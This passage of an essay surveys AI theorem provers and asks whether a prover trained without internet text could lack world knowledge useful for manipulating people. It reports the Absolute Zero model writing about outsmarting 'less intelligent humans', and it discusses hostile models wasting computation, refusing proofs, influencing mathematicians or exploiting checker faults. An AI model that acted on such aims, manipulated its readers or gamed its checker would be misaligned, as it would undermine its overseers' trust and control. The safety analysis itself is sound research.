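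The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Nobody knows whether real mathematics branches in this way when theorems are grouped by how hard real provers find them. Every point in the graph is a theorem, whereas a real conjecturer also proposes false statements. The framework also assumes a procedure that can list a theorem's neighbours. In practice this procedure is a language model, but the proof does not require one trained on human text. Any program that reliably made small changes in difficulty would work if the resulting graph were well connected.

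Exponential growth can also be worthless, since a prover might learn ever longer sums. Chen and Li mention that Minimo, a system that learns to conjecture from random weights, tended towards longer statements rather than deeper ones. They therefore propose measuring how diverse the conjecturer's output is. Start from a theorem drawn from the training data, take τ random steps through the graph, and let *q*(*x*) be the probability of ending at theorem *x*. Let π(*x*) be the share of time that a very long random walk would spend there. The diversity is

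1 / Σ [*q*(*x*)² / π(*x*)].

If π is the same for all *N* theorems and the walk is equally likely to end at any of *m* of them, this equals *m*/*N*, the fraction of the theorems that the walk can reach. A thousand variations on one inequality get a low score, because walks from all of them mostly end at the same few theorems.

Chen and Li use the measure to design a conjecturer that favours neighbours leading to unfamiliar parts of the graph. Their clearest result concerns graphs made of tightly linked clusters. Suppose each cluster contains 1,000 theorems, and each theorem has one link to each of five other clusters. A random step leaves the cluster about 0.5% of the time, while the improved conjecturer leaves about 83% of the time. Getting stuck in a cluster is a plausible model of what went wrong in Dong and Ma's early runs, where the conjecturer kept to inequalities. Chen and Li's remedy,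 unlike Dong and Ma's, does not need a human dataset to identify which topics matter. However, the guarantee covers only a special class of graphs, and Chen and Li prove mathematical results rather than train a prover.

### What "zero data" leaves out

*Absolute Zero: Reinforced Self-play Reasoning with Zero Data* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) claims greater independence from human problems. In its system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, one model invents programming puzzles and solves them, and a code executor checks both the puzzles and the answers. The method is close to that of the Self-play Theorem Prover, but the tasks are about computer programs instead of Lean theorems, and code execution replaces the kernel. Zhao and colleagues report that the system did better overall on coding and mathematics than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen examples.

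The "zero" refers to reinforcement learning, which uses no outside questions or answers, and not to pretraining. *Absolute Zero*, a summary on the blog Notes by Lex, gives the starting point as Qwen-2.5-7B, a general language model. The reasoner could therefore write programs, read English and answer questions about people before self-play began. A reader who took "zero" literally might think that the system had learned to reason from nothing, so "zero additional data" would be more accurate.

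The paper includes an example of what the pretrained weights contain. During training, a version built on Llama-3.1-8B was designing a Python function whose output would be hard to work out, and it wrote that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and present it as a sign that such systems may still need oversight.

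In one output, a model whose self-play used no outside tasks still wrote about people and compared their intelligence with that of machines. Puzzles about Python functions would not have taught it the word "humans", so it must have learned the concept in pretraining. This is enough to show that world knowledge from pretraining can stay usable through self-play.

The passage is poor evidence about the model's aims. The model was supposed to invent a difficult puzzle, and internet text is full of people boasting that their puzzles will defeat everyone. The original Llama model might respond to the same prompt with similar remarks. To find out whether self-play made them more likely, an experimenter would have to give both models the prompt thousands of times and compare how often the remarks appear. Even an increase would need careful interpretation, because reinforcement learning can strengthen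 any remark that accompanies a successful puzzle, whether or not the remark helped the model write it.

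## What happens when the prover reasons in natural language first?

A finished Lean proof contains the steps that satisfy the kernel, but it may not show how anyone thought of them. Mathematicians usually settle on an approach in ordinary language before they write any Lean. Many of the strongest provers now work in a similar way, writing informal reasoning in English, sometimes for pages, before they write the formal proof.

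Developers add natural-language reasoning in two ways. A single model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then write the Lean proof. Or a general-purpose model can plan the proof and break it into smaller statements, which a specialised prover then tries to prove. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from 2025, illustrates both, because its developers used the two-model arrangement to make training data for a single model.

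### From a plan to a proof

Take a small theorem as an illustration: 2*ab* ≤ *a*² + *b*² for all real numbers *a* and *b*. A general model might start with this plan:

> The square of *a* − *b* is never negative, so *a*² − 2*ab* + *b*² is at least zero. Moving 2*ab* to the other side gives *a*² + *b*² ≥ 2*ab*.

It would then turn the plan into a Lean skeleton:

```lean
theorem twice_product (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
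  have h₁ : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h₂ : (a - b) ^ 2 = a ^ 2 - 2 * a * b + b ^ 2 := by sorry
  sorry
```

The keyword `have` introduces an intermediate statement, or subgoal, that later steps can use. Each `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Lean accepts the skeleton with a warning. This acceptance confirms that the statements are well formed, but not that they are true.

A program can now give each gap to the specialised prover as a theorem of its own. For the second gap, the prover would receive this:

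```lean
example (a b : ℝ) (h₁ : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2) :
    (a - b) ^ 2 = a ^ 2 - 2 * a * b + b ^ 2 := by
  sorry
```

The earlier subgoal has become a hypothesis in case the prover needs it, though here it does not. Once the prover has filled all three gaps, the program puts the pieces together:

```lean
theorem twice_product (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  have h₁ : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := by exact sq_nonneg (a - b)
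  have h₂ : (a - b) ^ 2 = a ^ 2 - 2 * a * b + b ^ 2 := by ring
  linarith
```

`sq_nonneg` is the library fact that squares are not negative, `ring` multiplies out brackets, and `linarith` combines inequalities. None of these steps is difficult once somebody has thought of looking at (*a* − *b*)². That idea came from the general model, and the specialised prover could use it without reading any English.

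### How DeepSeek trained its second prover

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, began with DeepSeek-V3, a general language model. General models of the time struggled to write complete Lean proofs, but this one could outline them. The team made training examples as follows:

1. DeepSeek-V3 discusses a theorem in ordinary language and writes a skeleton with gaps.
2. A prover with 7 billion weights tries to fill each gap. Using a small model for this keeps down the cost of a long search.
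3. If it fills every gap, a program joins the pieces into a complete proof.
4. The team attaches that proof to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, so that one document runs from the first informal thoughts to the finished Lean.

They kept only theorems that the small prover could not prove in one go, and collected hundreds of these documents. They also used the subgoals as practice theorems for expert iteration, both with and without the earlier subgoals as hypotheses. This resembles using a conjecturer to invent new theorems, except that every new statement is a step towards a problem the team already had.

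Ren and colleagues then fine-tuned the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, on the joined documents and on a collection of Lean proofs without any reasoning. Next, they trained the model with reinforcement learning. In each round, it wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems and received a reward of 1 for every proof that Lean accepted. At first, its proofs often didn't follow its plans, so the team added a penalty for leaving out planned subgoals. The penalty improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps.

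The visible text of the training data therefore included DeepSeek-V3's English reasoning. This probably taught the largest prover little about the world, since that prover started from DeepSeek-V3's own base model and a few hundred documents about mathematics could hardly add much. The team also trained a smaller prover, with 7 billion weights, on the large one's output. The smaller prover started with much less knowledge, so it could learn more from this output, although the text was again about mathematics.

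### What the written reasoning adds

The finished prover can be prompted either to write a detailed plan before the proof or to write the proof alone. The table compares these two modes for the largest version. ProverBench, the team's own benchmark, includes 15 problems from the AIME, an American school competition.

| Benchmark | Attempts per problem | Proof alone | Reasoning, then proof |
|---|---|---|---|
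| miniF2F test | 8,192 | 78.3% | 88.9% |
| ProofNet test | 1,024 | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PutnamBench | 1,024 | 16 of 658 | 49 of 658 |
| ProverBench | 512 | 52.3% | 59.1% |
| AIME problems in ProverBench | 512 | 2 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

Reasoning also makes each attempt longer. On miniF2F, the model wrote about 6,750 tokens per attempt with reasoning and 760 without. But the extra text does not explain the whole advantage. With reasoning, the model solved 82.4% of the problems using 32 attempts and up to 216,000 tokens per problem. Without reasoning, it solved 78.3% using 8,192 attempts and up to 6.2 million tokens per problem, nearly 29 times as many.

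With one attempt, the two modes scored 61.9% and 59.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The advantage of planning grew with more attempts, perhaps because a new plan leads to a different kind of proof, while repeated attempts without a plan tend to be similar.

The small version's results on PutnamBench were one odd exception. It solved 23 problems without reasoning and only 11 with it. The large version failed to solve 13 of the problems that the small one solved, and Ren and colleagues noticed that the small one often relied on the same two library facts about the sizes of finite sets. They present this as a skill that the model discovered in reinforcement learning. But when one narrow trick solves many hard problems, it is also worth checking the problem statements and the proof checker for faults.

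The comparison does not isolate world knowledge, because both modes use the same weights. It also does not fully remove informal reasoning. When asked for only a proof, the large model often put short English comments in its Lean code, which Ren and colleagues think may serve as reasoning steps. The experiment is good evidence that working in English helps a model that has learned from English, but it is no evidence that facts about people or places help.

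A plan can contain mistakes and still be useful. Ren and colleagues print the model's full answer to a 1992 Olympiad problem about whole numbers *p*, *q* and *r*, with 1 < *p* < *q* < *r*. The task is to show that if (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1)(*r* − 1) divides *pqr* − 1, the numbers are 2, 4, 8 or 3, 5, 15. The answer uses *k* for the quotient, shows that *k* is less than 4, and works through *k* = 1, 2 and 3. It includes several corrections, but some errors remain. In one case it gives (3*q* − 6)(4*r* − 8) as −47, although the equation it started from makes the product 20. The product must be at least 72 in that case, so there is no solution with either number.

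The skeleton for this problem is surprisingly unhelpful, because three of its subgoals are easy bounds such as *p* ≥ 2 and the fourth restates the original theorem. The English plan seems to have helped more, because the finished Lean proof also introduces *k* and splits into the same three cases. The plan contains no facts about the world, though it reads like a person thinking aloud.

### General models inside the leading provers

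Systems of this kind improved quickly on PutnamBench. The 2025 figures below come from Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025* and *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*, which collect results from developers. The last row is from the developer's own page, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*. The benchmark had around 660 problems in 2025 and has 672 now.

| System | Date of listing | Problems solved |
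|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, largest version | September 2025 | 47 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, with self-correction | September 2025 | 86 |
| Hilbert, with gpt-oss-120b | September 2025 | 88 |
| Hilbert, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | September 2025 | 462 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | 580 |
| Aleph Prover | August 2026 | 672 |

Hilbert builds formal proofs recursively, using informal reasoning from a general model. With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it did about as well as Goedel-Prover-V2 did without such help. With Google's stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, it solved five times as many problems. This suggests that the general model's ability matters a lot, although the two runs may have differed in other ways.

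A prover can get a high score without writing a plan in English. AlphaProof, which searches for one Lean tactic at a time and writes no plan, solved 56.1% of the benchmark with 500 TPU-days per problem. The first Seed-Prover solved 50.4%, and Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 87.9%. These systems used very different amounts and kinds of computation, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the difference comes from informal reasoning.

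By autumn 2026, PutnamBench could no longer separate the best systems. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five that report solving all 672 problems, including one from NEAR AI built on the general model DeepSeek V4. Aleph Prover took about six hours per proof and broke each into an average of 18 lemmas. Logical Intelligence puts the mean cost at $74 per problem, or roughly $50,000 for the full set, with one problem costing nearly $1,500.

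The leaderboard on Lean's website has harder problems. Most are known theorems that have long proofs but need only Mathlib's existing definitions and perhaps a page of additions to state. In June 2026, ByteDance's Seed Prover was in first place with 45 problems solved. By late November, Axiom Prover led with 264, including a recent theorem about the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a line segment in every direction. The organisers had added problems in the meantime, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

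*AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, by the company Axiom Math, describes Axiom Prover as a "multi-agent ensemble", meaning that several AI agents work together. The system solved eight of the twelve problems in the 2025 Putnam competition before the contest ended and the other four over the next few days. The first problem took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens, and the proof is 652 lines long.

Some tests use no specialised prover. Epoch AI describes ProofBench, in which a general model receives a theorem in English and a Lean statement that experts have vetted. The model can search Mathlib and run code over up to 40 turns before it submits a proof. This is the single-model arrangement again, but with a commercial model built for many purposes besides proving theorems.

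### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

OpenAI built the specialised prover GPT-f in 2020, but the company's recent results in mathematics come from general models. In July 2025, one of these models solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without Lean or any other tool, and three former medallists graded them.

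A year later, the company was using Lean to check research. In August 2026 it published ten results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that its AI system generated the arguments and the company helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs. Quartz reported that the Lean proofs of all ten results contained no `sorry`.

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, from a model it had not released. They form 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computation as three hours of reasoning in ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a Scientific American report that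 nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt.

This time, about 42% of the main results were formalised in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Anyone can run those Lean files and confirm that the kernel accepts them, without trusting OpenAI or the model, but a person still has to check that each Lean statement expresses the result in the manuscript. For the other results, readers have only the informal argument.

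Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one manuscript's argument and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three on October 7. It also revised fourteen others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the work, but the group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

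*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) is the most careful outside comparison of a manuscript with its Lean version. It examines an earlier result. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with both a paper and a Lean proof. The comparison found that the two do not match. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. Another estimate has a different bound in the Lean version, proved by a different argument.

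They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that, according to OpenAI, its models may have found two distinct proofs. The kernel's check therefore supports the theorem but not the paper's explanation of why it is true.

Bastounis and colleagues show how this can happen with a much smaller example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is not negative when *x* ≥ −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the product is −1 but the polynomial is 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof. That helps anyone who wants the theorem, but the successful check doesn't show whether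 the original argument was correct.

Outsiders can check even less of a later claim. On October 26, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the problem that Zoellner cited in 2024 as far harder than the Putnam. The company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

### A model with world knowledge at run time

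When a language model only translates problems or generates theorems for training, developers can switch it off before the prover runs. Its knowledge of people then matters only if some of it passed into the prover. A system like Hilbert, however, uses the general model in every search. Even if developers trained the specialised prover from random weights, on data stripped of every comment and descriptive name, the complete system would still contain the general model's knowledge of people, such as what a system administrator is.

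A related problem with the single-model arrangement is that the prover has more opportunity to use any facts it has inherited. AlphaProof has little opportunity because it writes short tactics. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 can write up to 32,768 tokens in each training attempt, mostly in English, the language from which its base model learned about the world. Rewarding proofs that follow English reasoning also gives the model constant practice in English, so its inherited knowledge seems more likely to stay usable than it would in a prover that writes only Lean.

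How much this matters for safety depends on what the general model can see and who reads its output. In the strictest version, the model would receive a theorem with uninformative names and return a proof skeleton. A program would delete the comments, pass the gaps to the specialised prover and discard the English plan. If people then read only their own theorem and the kernel's result, the general model would have little chance to influence them. A hostile model could still waste computation or refuse to find a proof, but it could not make a sound kernel accept a false theorem.

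OpenAI's manuscripts are close to the opposite case. Mathematicians are meant to read and learn from them, so the model reaches human readers through hundreds of documents. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model influences which problems people pay attention to as well as what they read about them. There is no sign that it has used either opportunity to manipulate anyone, but the argument that a prover cannot manipulate people because it doesn't know they exist clearly does not apply to this model.

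Tools give a prover another way to use world knowledge. A prover without that knowledge could find Lean's file commands only by trial and error, but a general model has probably read the documentation. If developers also let the model run code and search a library, as in ProofBench, they have to rely on isolating the computer, because they can no longer assume the model knows nothing about computers.

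The specialised model in a two-model system could still lack world knowledge, which might be useful if developers later found a planner that lacked it too. Hilbert's results do not show whether such a planner would be good enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a far better planner than gpt-oss-120b, but both are general-purpose models with plenty of world knowledge, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of world knowledge from that of mathematical ability.

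## How well do provers do without internet-pretrained models?

Some researchers have trained provers from random weights, without internet text or training data from a language model. These systems are the best available evidence of what a prover can do without either. They do very well in olympiad geometry but are still at the level of beginners' exercises in more general mathematics.

### Minimo starts from axioms

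*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a network that proposes theorems and proves them. It starts with random weights and the axioms of arithmetic, propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if") or groups (structures with one operation that can always be undone). Minimo has about 8.45 million weights, compared with AlphaProof's 3 billion.

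A network with random weights would almost never write a well-formed statement. Minimo therefore uses a program that lists the symbols that could come next in a well-formed statement, and the network chooses only from that list. After "0 + 0 =", for example, the network can write a number but not another equals sign. The resulting statements are always well-formed, but at first Minimo can't prove most of them, and many are false.

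Minimo then searches for a proof, using the same network to estimate which steps are promising. The Self-play Theorem Prover measures difficulty by counting successful attempts, but Minimo uses the probability that its network assigns to the steps of the finished proof. It labels the tenth of proved statements with the least likely proofs "hard", the half with the most likely proofs "trivial" and the rest "easy". After training on these labels, the network can respond to a request for a hard conjecture, and what counts as hard changes as the network improves.

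In the first rounds, Minimo proves only 10 to 20% of its conjectures. It also learns from its failures, through a method called hindsight relabelling. Suppose it conjectures that 2 + 1 = 0. The search fails, but along the way it may prove that 2 + 1 = 3, and Minimo can train on that proof as if 2 + 1 = 3 had been the goal. A single search can supply hundreds of new true statements this way. When Poesia and colleagues switched relabelling off, the network ended up proposing only easy conjectures, often 0 = 0 with unnecessary assumptions attached.

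### What Minimo can prove

Poesia and colleagues tested Minimo on human-written theorems that it had not seen in training. The logic test used theorems from a 1952 textbook by Stephen Kleene. The arithmetic test used ten levels of the Natural Number Game, the beginners' exercises that Li later renamed. Minimo got better at both tests over its five rounds of training.

Minimo proved four of the logic theorems only after the last round, including the fact that if A is equivalent to B, then B is equivalent to A. In arithmetic, only the final network proved that (*n* + 1) + *m* = (*n* + *m*) + 1. This is harder than it looks, because Minimo's axioms cover adding one to the second number in a sum, but not to the first. The proof needs induction on *m*, and Minimo took 12 steps for the inductive part, while a person took 7. Some of the other levels are much easier, such as proving that *xy* + *z*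 equals itself.

The ten levels do not include *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, called `swap_sum` earlier, because the test left out any level that refers to earlier lemmas. The usual proof of `swap_sum` relies on two lemmas, 0 + *n* = *n* and the fact above about (*n* + 1) + *m*. Minimo has no library of proved results, so it starts every proof from the axioms and has to prove any lemma it needs again inside the longer proof.

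Without lemmas, proofs can be exponentially longer, and they soon become too long for any search to find. The lack of a library also affects the conjectures. Minimo mostly makes them harder by making them longer, as in this one about groups, where *e* is the element that changes nothing:

> If *e* = (*g*⁻¹)², then *e*² = *e*(*e*(*e*((*g*⁻¹)²))).

The proof takes nine steps, more than for any other conjecture in that round, but the result isn't useful. Poesia and colleagues say that Minimo needs a way to accumulate definitions and results, and a way to identify which ones are useful or interesting. Their search program would also have to change, because it becomes very slow when there are many known facts to choose from.

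### A prover that builds its own library

Ota, Osa and Harada (2026) tried to supply the missing library in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*. Their system also starts from random weights, but it works only in propositional logic, with three axioms and one rule of inference, which lets it conclude Y from X and "if X then Y". At each step, the system either writes down an axiom or applies the rule, so even proving "if A then A" takes five steps.

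Every theorem the system proves becomes a goal for later practice. At the end of each round, the system also promotes some theorems to lemmas that it can use in one step. It first removes any theorem that is a special case of another. Among the rest, it prefers theorems that it has proved before but usually fails to prove again. If it has attempted a theorem *n* times and succeeded *m* times, it estimates the chance of proving it again as (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One success in 18 attempts gives 2/20, or 10%. Such a theorem is a good candidate because storing it saves a proof that would be hard to find again.

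After six rounds, the system had discovered tens of thousands of theorems and chosen 38 as lemmas. Its discoveries included 30% of the problems in a 30-problem version of Kleene's list. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, solved about 23% of the same problems. This comparison favors the small system, which made more than 1.2 million proof attempts while GPT-5 had one attempt per problem. Ota and colleagues do not claim that their method is generally better. Minimo's results on Kleene's theorems are not comparable either, because it used a more convenient set of rules.

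The 38 lemmas helped GPT-5 when Ota and colleagues put them in its prompt. One is the principle that anything follows from a contradiction, which any logician would have included. Another is a clumsy four-variable formula that does not appear in the benchmark. GPT-5 needed both to prove a statement it had failed to prove without them.

So a prover can build a useful library without human examples, at least in a subject as small as propositional logic. But propositional logic is unusually favourable, because a computer can settle any statement in it by checking every combination of true and false, though this may take a very long time. No method can settle every statement in arithmetic. Ota and colleagues have not yet tried their method in a richer system.

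### AlphaGeometry learns from random diagrams

The strongest results without internet pretraining are in plane geometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents AlphaGeometry, which combines a language model trained from scratch with a symbolic engine, a conventional program that applies fixed rules of deduction.

AlphaGeometry's deduction engine can derive facts about the points in a diagram but cannot add new points. Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to show that the angles at B and C are equal. A standard proof adds the midpoint D of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have the same three side lengths, so the angles at B and C are equal. D is called an auxiliary point because the problem does not mention it. AlphaGeometry's language model proposes points like D, and the engine tries again with each new point.

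To make AlphaGeometry's training data, a program draws a random diagram and the deduction engine deduces everything it can about it. The program then picks a deduced fact and traces which points its proof used. If the proof used a point that isn't needed to state the fact, that point becomes an example of a useful auxiliary point. This method produced 100 million training examples without any human-written problems or proofs. AlphaGeometry reportedly solved 25 of 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads.

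A network trained this way has very little opportunity to learn about the world. The formal language has tokens for points, numbers, references to earlier steps and relations such as "these points lie on one circle", but no tokens for people. Training doesn't start from another model's weights, and no language model writes the training data, so hidden signals from such a model are not a concern.

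Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaGeometry's successor in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. AlphaGeometry 2 has a richer language, a much faster engine and about 300 million training theorems. In Google DeepMind's entry at the 2024 Olympiad, Hubert and colleagues gave it the plane geometry problem because Mathlib lacked notions such as incircles, which made many geometry questions impractical even to state in Lean.

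The table gives the number of problems solved in two sets. The first covers all the Olympiad geometry from 2000 to 2024, which Chervonyi and colleagues split into 50 problems. The second is an older set of 30 problems.

| System | Of 50 | Of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| First AlphaGeometry, engine only | 14 | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry 2, engine only | 16 | 15 |
| First AlphaGeometry | 27 | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 with the first version's setup | 38 | 28 |
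| AlphaGeometry 2, full system | 42 | 30 |
| Average human gold medallist | 40.9 | 25.9 |

### Did pretraining help AlphaGeometry 2?

AlphaGeometry 2 uses Google's Gemini in several ways. All its language models have an architecture based on Gemini's, but that alone doesn't give them Gemini's knowledge. Some start from random weights and train only on geometry, while others start from Gemini models already trained on mathematics. Separately, an ordinary Gemini model translates problems from English into the formal language, and it succeeded on 33 of 44.

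Chervonyi and colleagues compared two language models of about 3 billion weights. One started from random weights, and the other had already been trained on public mathematics datasets. The pretrained model was better at predicting the geometry data at first, but by 200 billion tokens the two were equally good. They also did equally well on the Olympiad problems. The two models proposed slightly different auxiliary points, so Chervonyi and colleagues used both kinds in the full system.

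The score of 38 problems in the table may come from a system with no pretrained model. Chervonyi and colleagues elsewhere use "AG1 setup" to mean training from scratch in the formal language. If the term means the same in the table, pretraining can account for at most 4 of the 42 problems the full system solved, and probably fewer, because the full system also has a better search.

GPT-f, by contrast, gained a good deal from pretraining. The amount of formal data could explain the difference. GPT-f trained on about 3 million proof steps, while AlphaGeometry 2 trained on 300 million theorems with proofs. If pretraining mainly makes up for a shortage of formal data, it should help less as that data grows.

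InternGeometry, a later system presented in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025), supports this explanation. It is a language-model agent that works with a symbolic engine, and it solved 44 of the 50 problems after training on only 13,000 geometry examples, or 0.004% of AlphaGeometry 2's data. The pretrained model apparently made a huge amount of geometry data unnecessary. Pretraining is a convenience for developers who can easily generate that data, but it may be much harder to replace in areas where nobody can.

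However, olympiad geometry may be a poor test of what pretraining adds, because it isn't clear how much the neural network matters. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) replaced the network with random guesses. Their system solved 25 of the 30 older problems, as many as the first AlphaGeometry had claimed. (They also found an error in one of AlphaGeometry's proofs, which would reduce its score to 24.) With simple rules for choosing points, such as preferring a place where three lines meet, their system solved 28. Their engine was about 20 times faster than the original AlphaGeometry's, which helps when most guesses are bad.

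*Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu et al., 2024) combines a symbolic engine with a method from the 1970s that turns geometry into polynomial equations. The combination came within four problems of AlphaGeometry's score without a neural network. If random points and old algebra do nearly as well as a trained network, two trained networks could easily get the same score even if one had learned much more mathematics.

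### Learning to prove facts about integer sequences

In *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch*, Gauthier and Urban (2025) trained a network on problems from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Each problem gives two programs that appear to produce the same sequence and asks for a proof that they always do. For the sequence 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, one program adds up the numbers from 1 to *x*, and the other computes (*x*² + *x*)/2.

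The difficulty is finding the right statement to prove by induction. If *v*(*x*) is the output of the first program, the statement *x*² + *x* = 2*v*(*x*) works. It is true at 0, and when *x* grows by one, both sides grow by 2(*x* + 1). The network proposes such statements, and the SMT solver Z3 has a fifth of a second to complete the proof with each one. Successful proposals become training data for the next round.

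Gauthier and Urban's network started with random weights and had no examples to learn from, so they began with brute force. A program generated statements from a grammar they had designed and discarded any that failed on small numbers. This solved 2,506 of the 16,197 problems. After about three months on four old graphics cards, the total reached 5,565. Three standard solvers together solved 2,265 with a minute per problem, and the same solvers with hand-written induction strategies solved 5,079. Gauthier and Urban's system solved 1,272 problems that the solvers with hand-written strategies missed, and it missed 786 that those solvers solved.

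Some of the progress came in jumps. At one point the network found a statement that uses one sequence to relate successive terms of another. The same pattern worked for many pairs of programs, and within ten rounds the number of solutions containing it rose from 1 to 31. Nobody had told the network to look at differences between successive terms, a technique that mathematicians use all the time.

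### What people still choose

None of these systems is free of human selection, and the phrase "from scratch" describes only the network's weights.

| System | What people chose |
|---|---|
| Minimo | Three subjects and their axioms, the formal language, hints on how to apply the axioms |
| Ota and colleagues' system | One system of logic, the criteria for a useful lemma |
| AlphaGeometry 1 and 2 | The geometric relations, the rules of deduction, the ways to construct a diagram |
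| Gauthier and Urban's system | The integer sequences, the grammar for induction statements |

Minimo's hints mark some rules for reasoning forward from known facts and others for reasoning backward from the goal. Its axioms for groups also include *ab* = *ba*, which holds in only some groups, so the network is never trained on groups where this fails.

The choices in AlphaGeometry 2 are more closely tied to the test. Chervonyi and colleagues extended the formal language to cover 88% of the Olympiad problems, up from 66%. Random diagrams produce good practice for the Olympiad partly because people designed the language and the rules with Olympiad geometry in mind. The integer sequences reflect human interests even more directly, since people choose which ones go into the encyclopedia. However, Gauthier and Urban's network is given only the programs, which their earlier system wrote, and not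 the descriptions of the sequences.

Little of this is world knowledge.

### Do strong provers need human data?

Outside geometry, provers without pretraining are far behind those with it. Minimo proves early exercises from a beginners' course, while the leading systems solve every problem in PutnamBench. People disagree about whether this is because provers need human data to find relevant mathematics, or because few people have seriously tried to build provers without human data.

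The case for human data is that self-play keeps a Go program's training relevant to real games, but doesn't keep a prover's training relevant to the mathematics people care about. A Go program trained on boards where every point is randomly black, white or empty would learn about positions that never occur in a game, and would probably play real games badly. Similarly, a prover trained by self-play may be good at arbitrary statements but bad at the ones people care about. AlphaProof avoids this by training on human problems, which are like Go positions without the next moves.

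Minimo's long and pointless conjectures are what we would expect from this argument. The Self-play Theorem Prover began with far more mathematical knowledge but still needed a human dataset to stop it from concentrating on inequalities. Even a system with no neural network can need human guidance. *Generative Logic* (2025) describes a program that generated 1,001 conjectures from the Peano axioms on a laptop and proved 129 theorems in a few minutes, but its developers manually supplied the conjectures leading to the fundamental theorem of arithmetic.

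There may be ways to find relevant statements with much less human data. *Designing Game of Theorems* proposes a contest in which two versions of a prover work on the same human conjecture. Each collects the smaller statements it proves along the way, then tries to prove the other's. A program modifies the winner, and the contest starts again. The statements are relevant because they arise in the search for a proof that somebody wants. The paper gives only a design, with no experiments.

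There is also a strong case that provers trained from random weights do worse because they have received less effort and computing power. A Minimo run produces 1,000 conjectures, while the Self-play Theorem Prover generated 3.6 million. The main Minimo experiments took 12 GPU-days in total, while AlphaProof sometimes used 500 chip-days on a single problem. The chips are of different kinds, but this hardly matters with a gap that large. Developers also have little reason to try random weights when base models are free.

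More computing power alone would probably not be enough for Minimo. Because it has no library of lemmas, much of the extra power would go into longer proofs from the axioms. Ota and colleagues' results suggest that better methods could help without human data, though their lemma library has only been useful in propositional logic.

There seems to be fairly good evidence that provers need some human guidance about what is relevant, since every successful system here had it. But the guidance did not have to come from internet text. In geometry, a suitable language and set of rules were enough, and Gauthier and Urban used a list of problems. A developer who wants a prover with little world knowledge can provide this kind of guidance and still start from random weights.

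Some people want a stricter test, in which a system learns without any human text, problems or libraries and then solves more than 95% of Olympiad problems stated in basic set theory. No system described here comes close to passing. This test is stricter than the safety argument requires, because it excludes human mathematics as well as knowledge of the world. A more useful experiment would train a network with random starting weights on AlphaProof's 80 million translated statements, with the descriptive names removed, using about as much computing power as AlphaProof did. None of these projects tried anything on that scale, so nobody knows how much worse a leading prover would do without pretraining.

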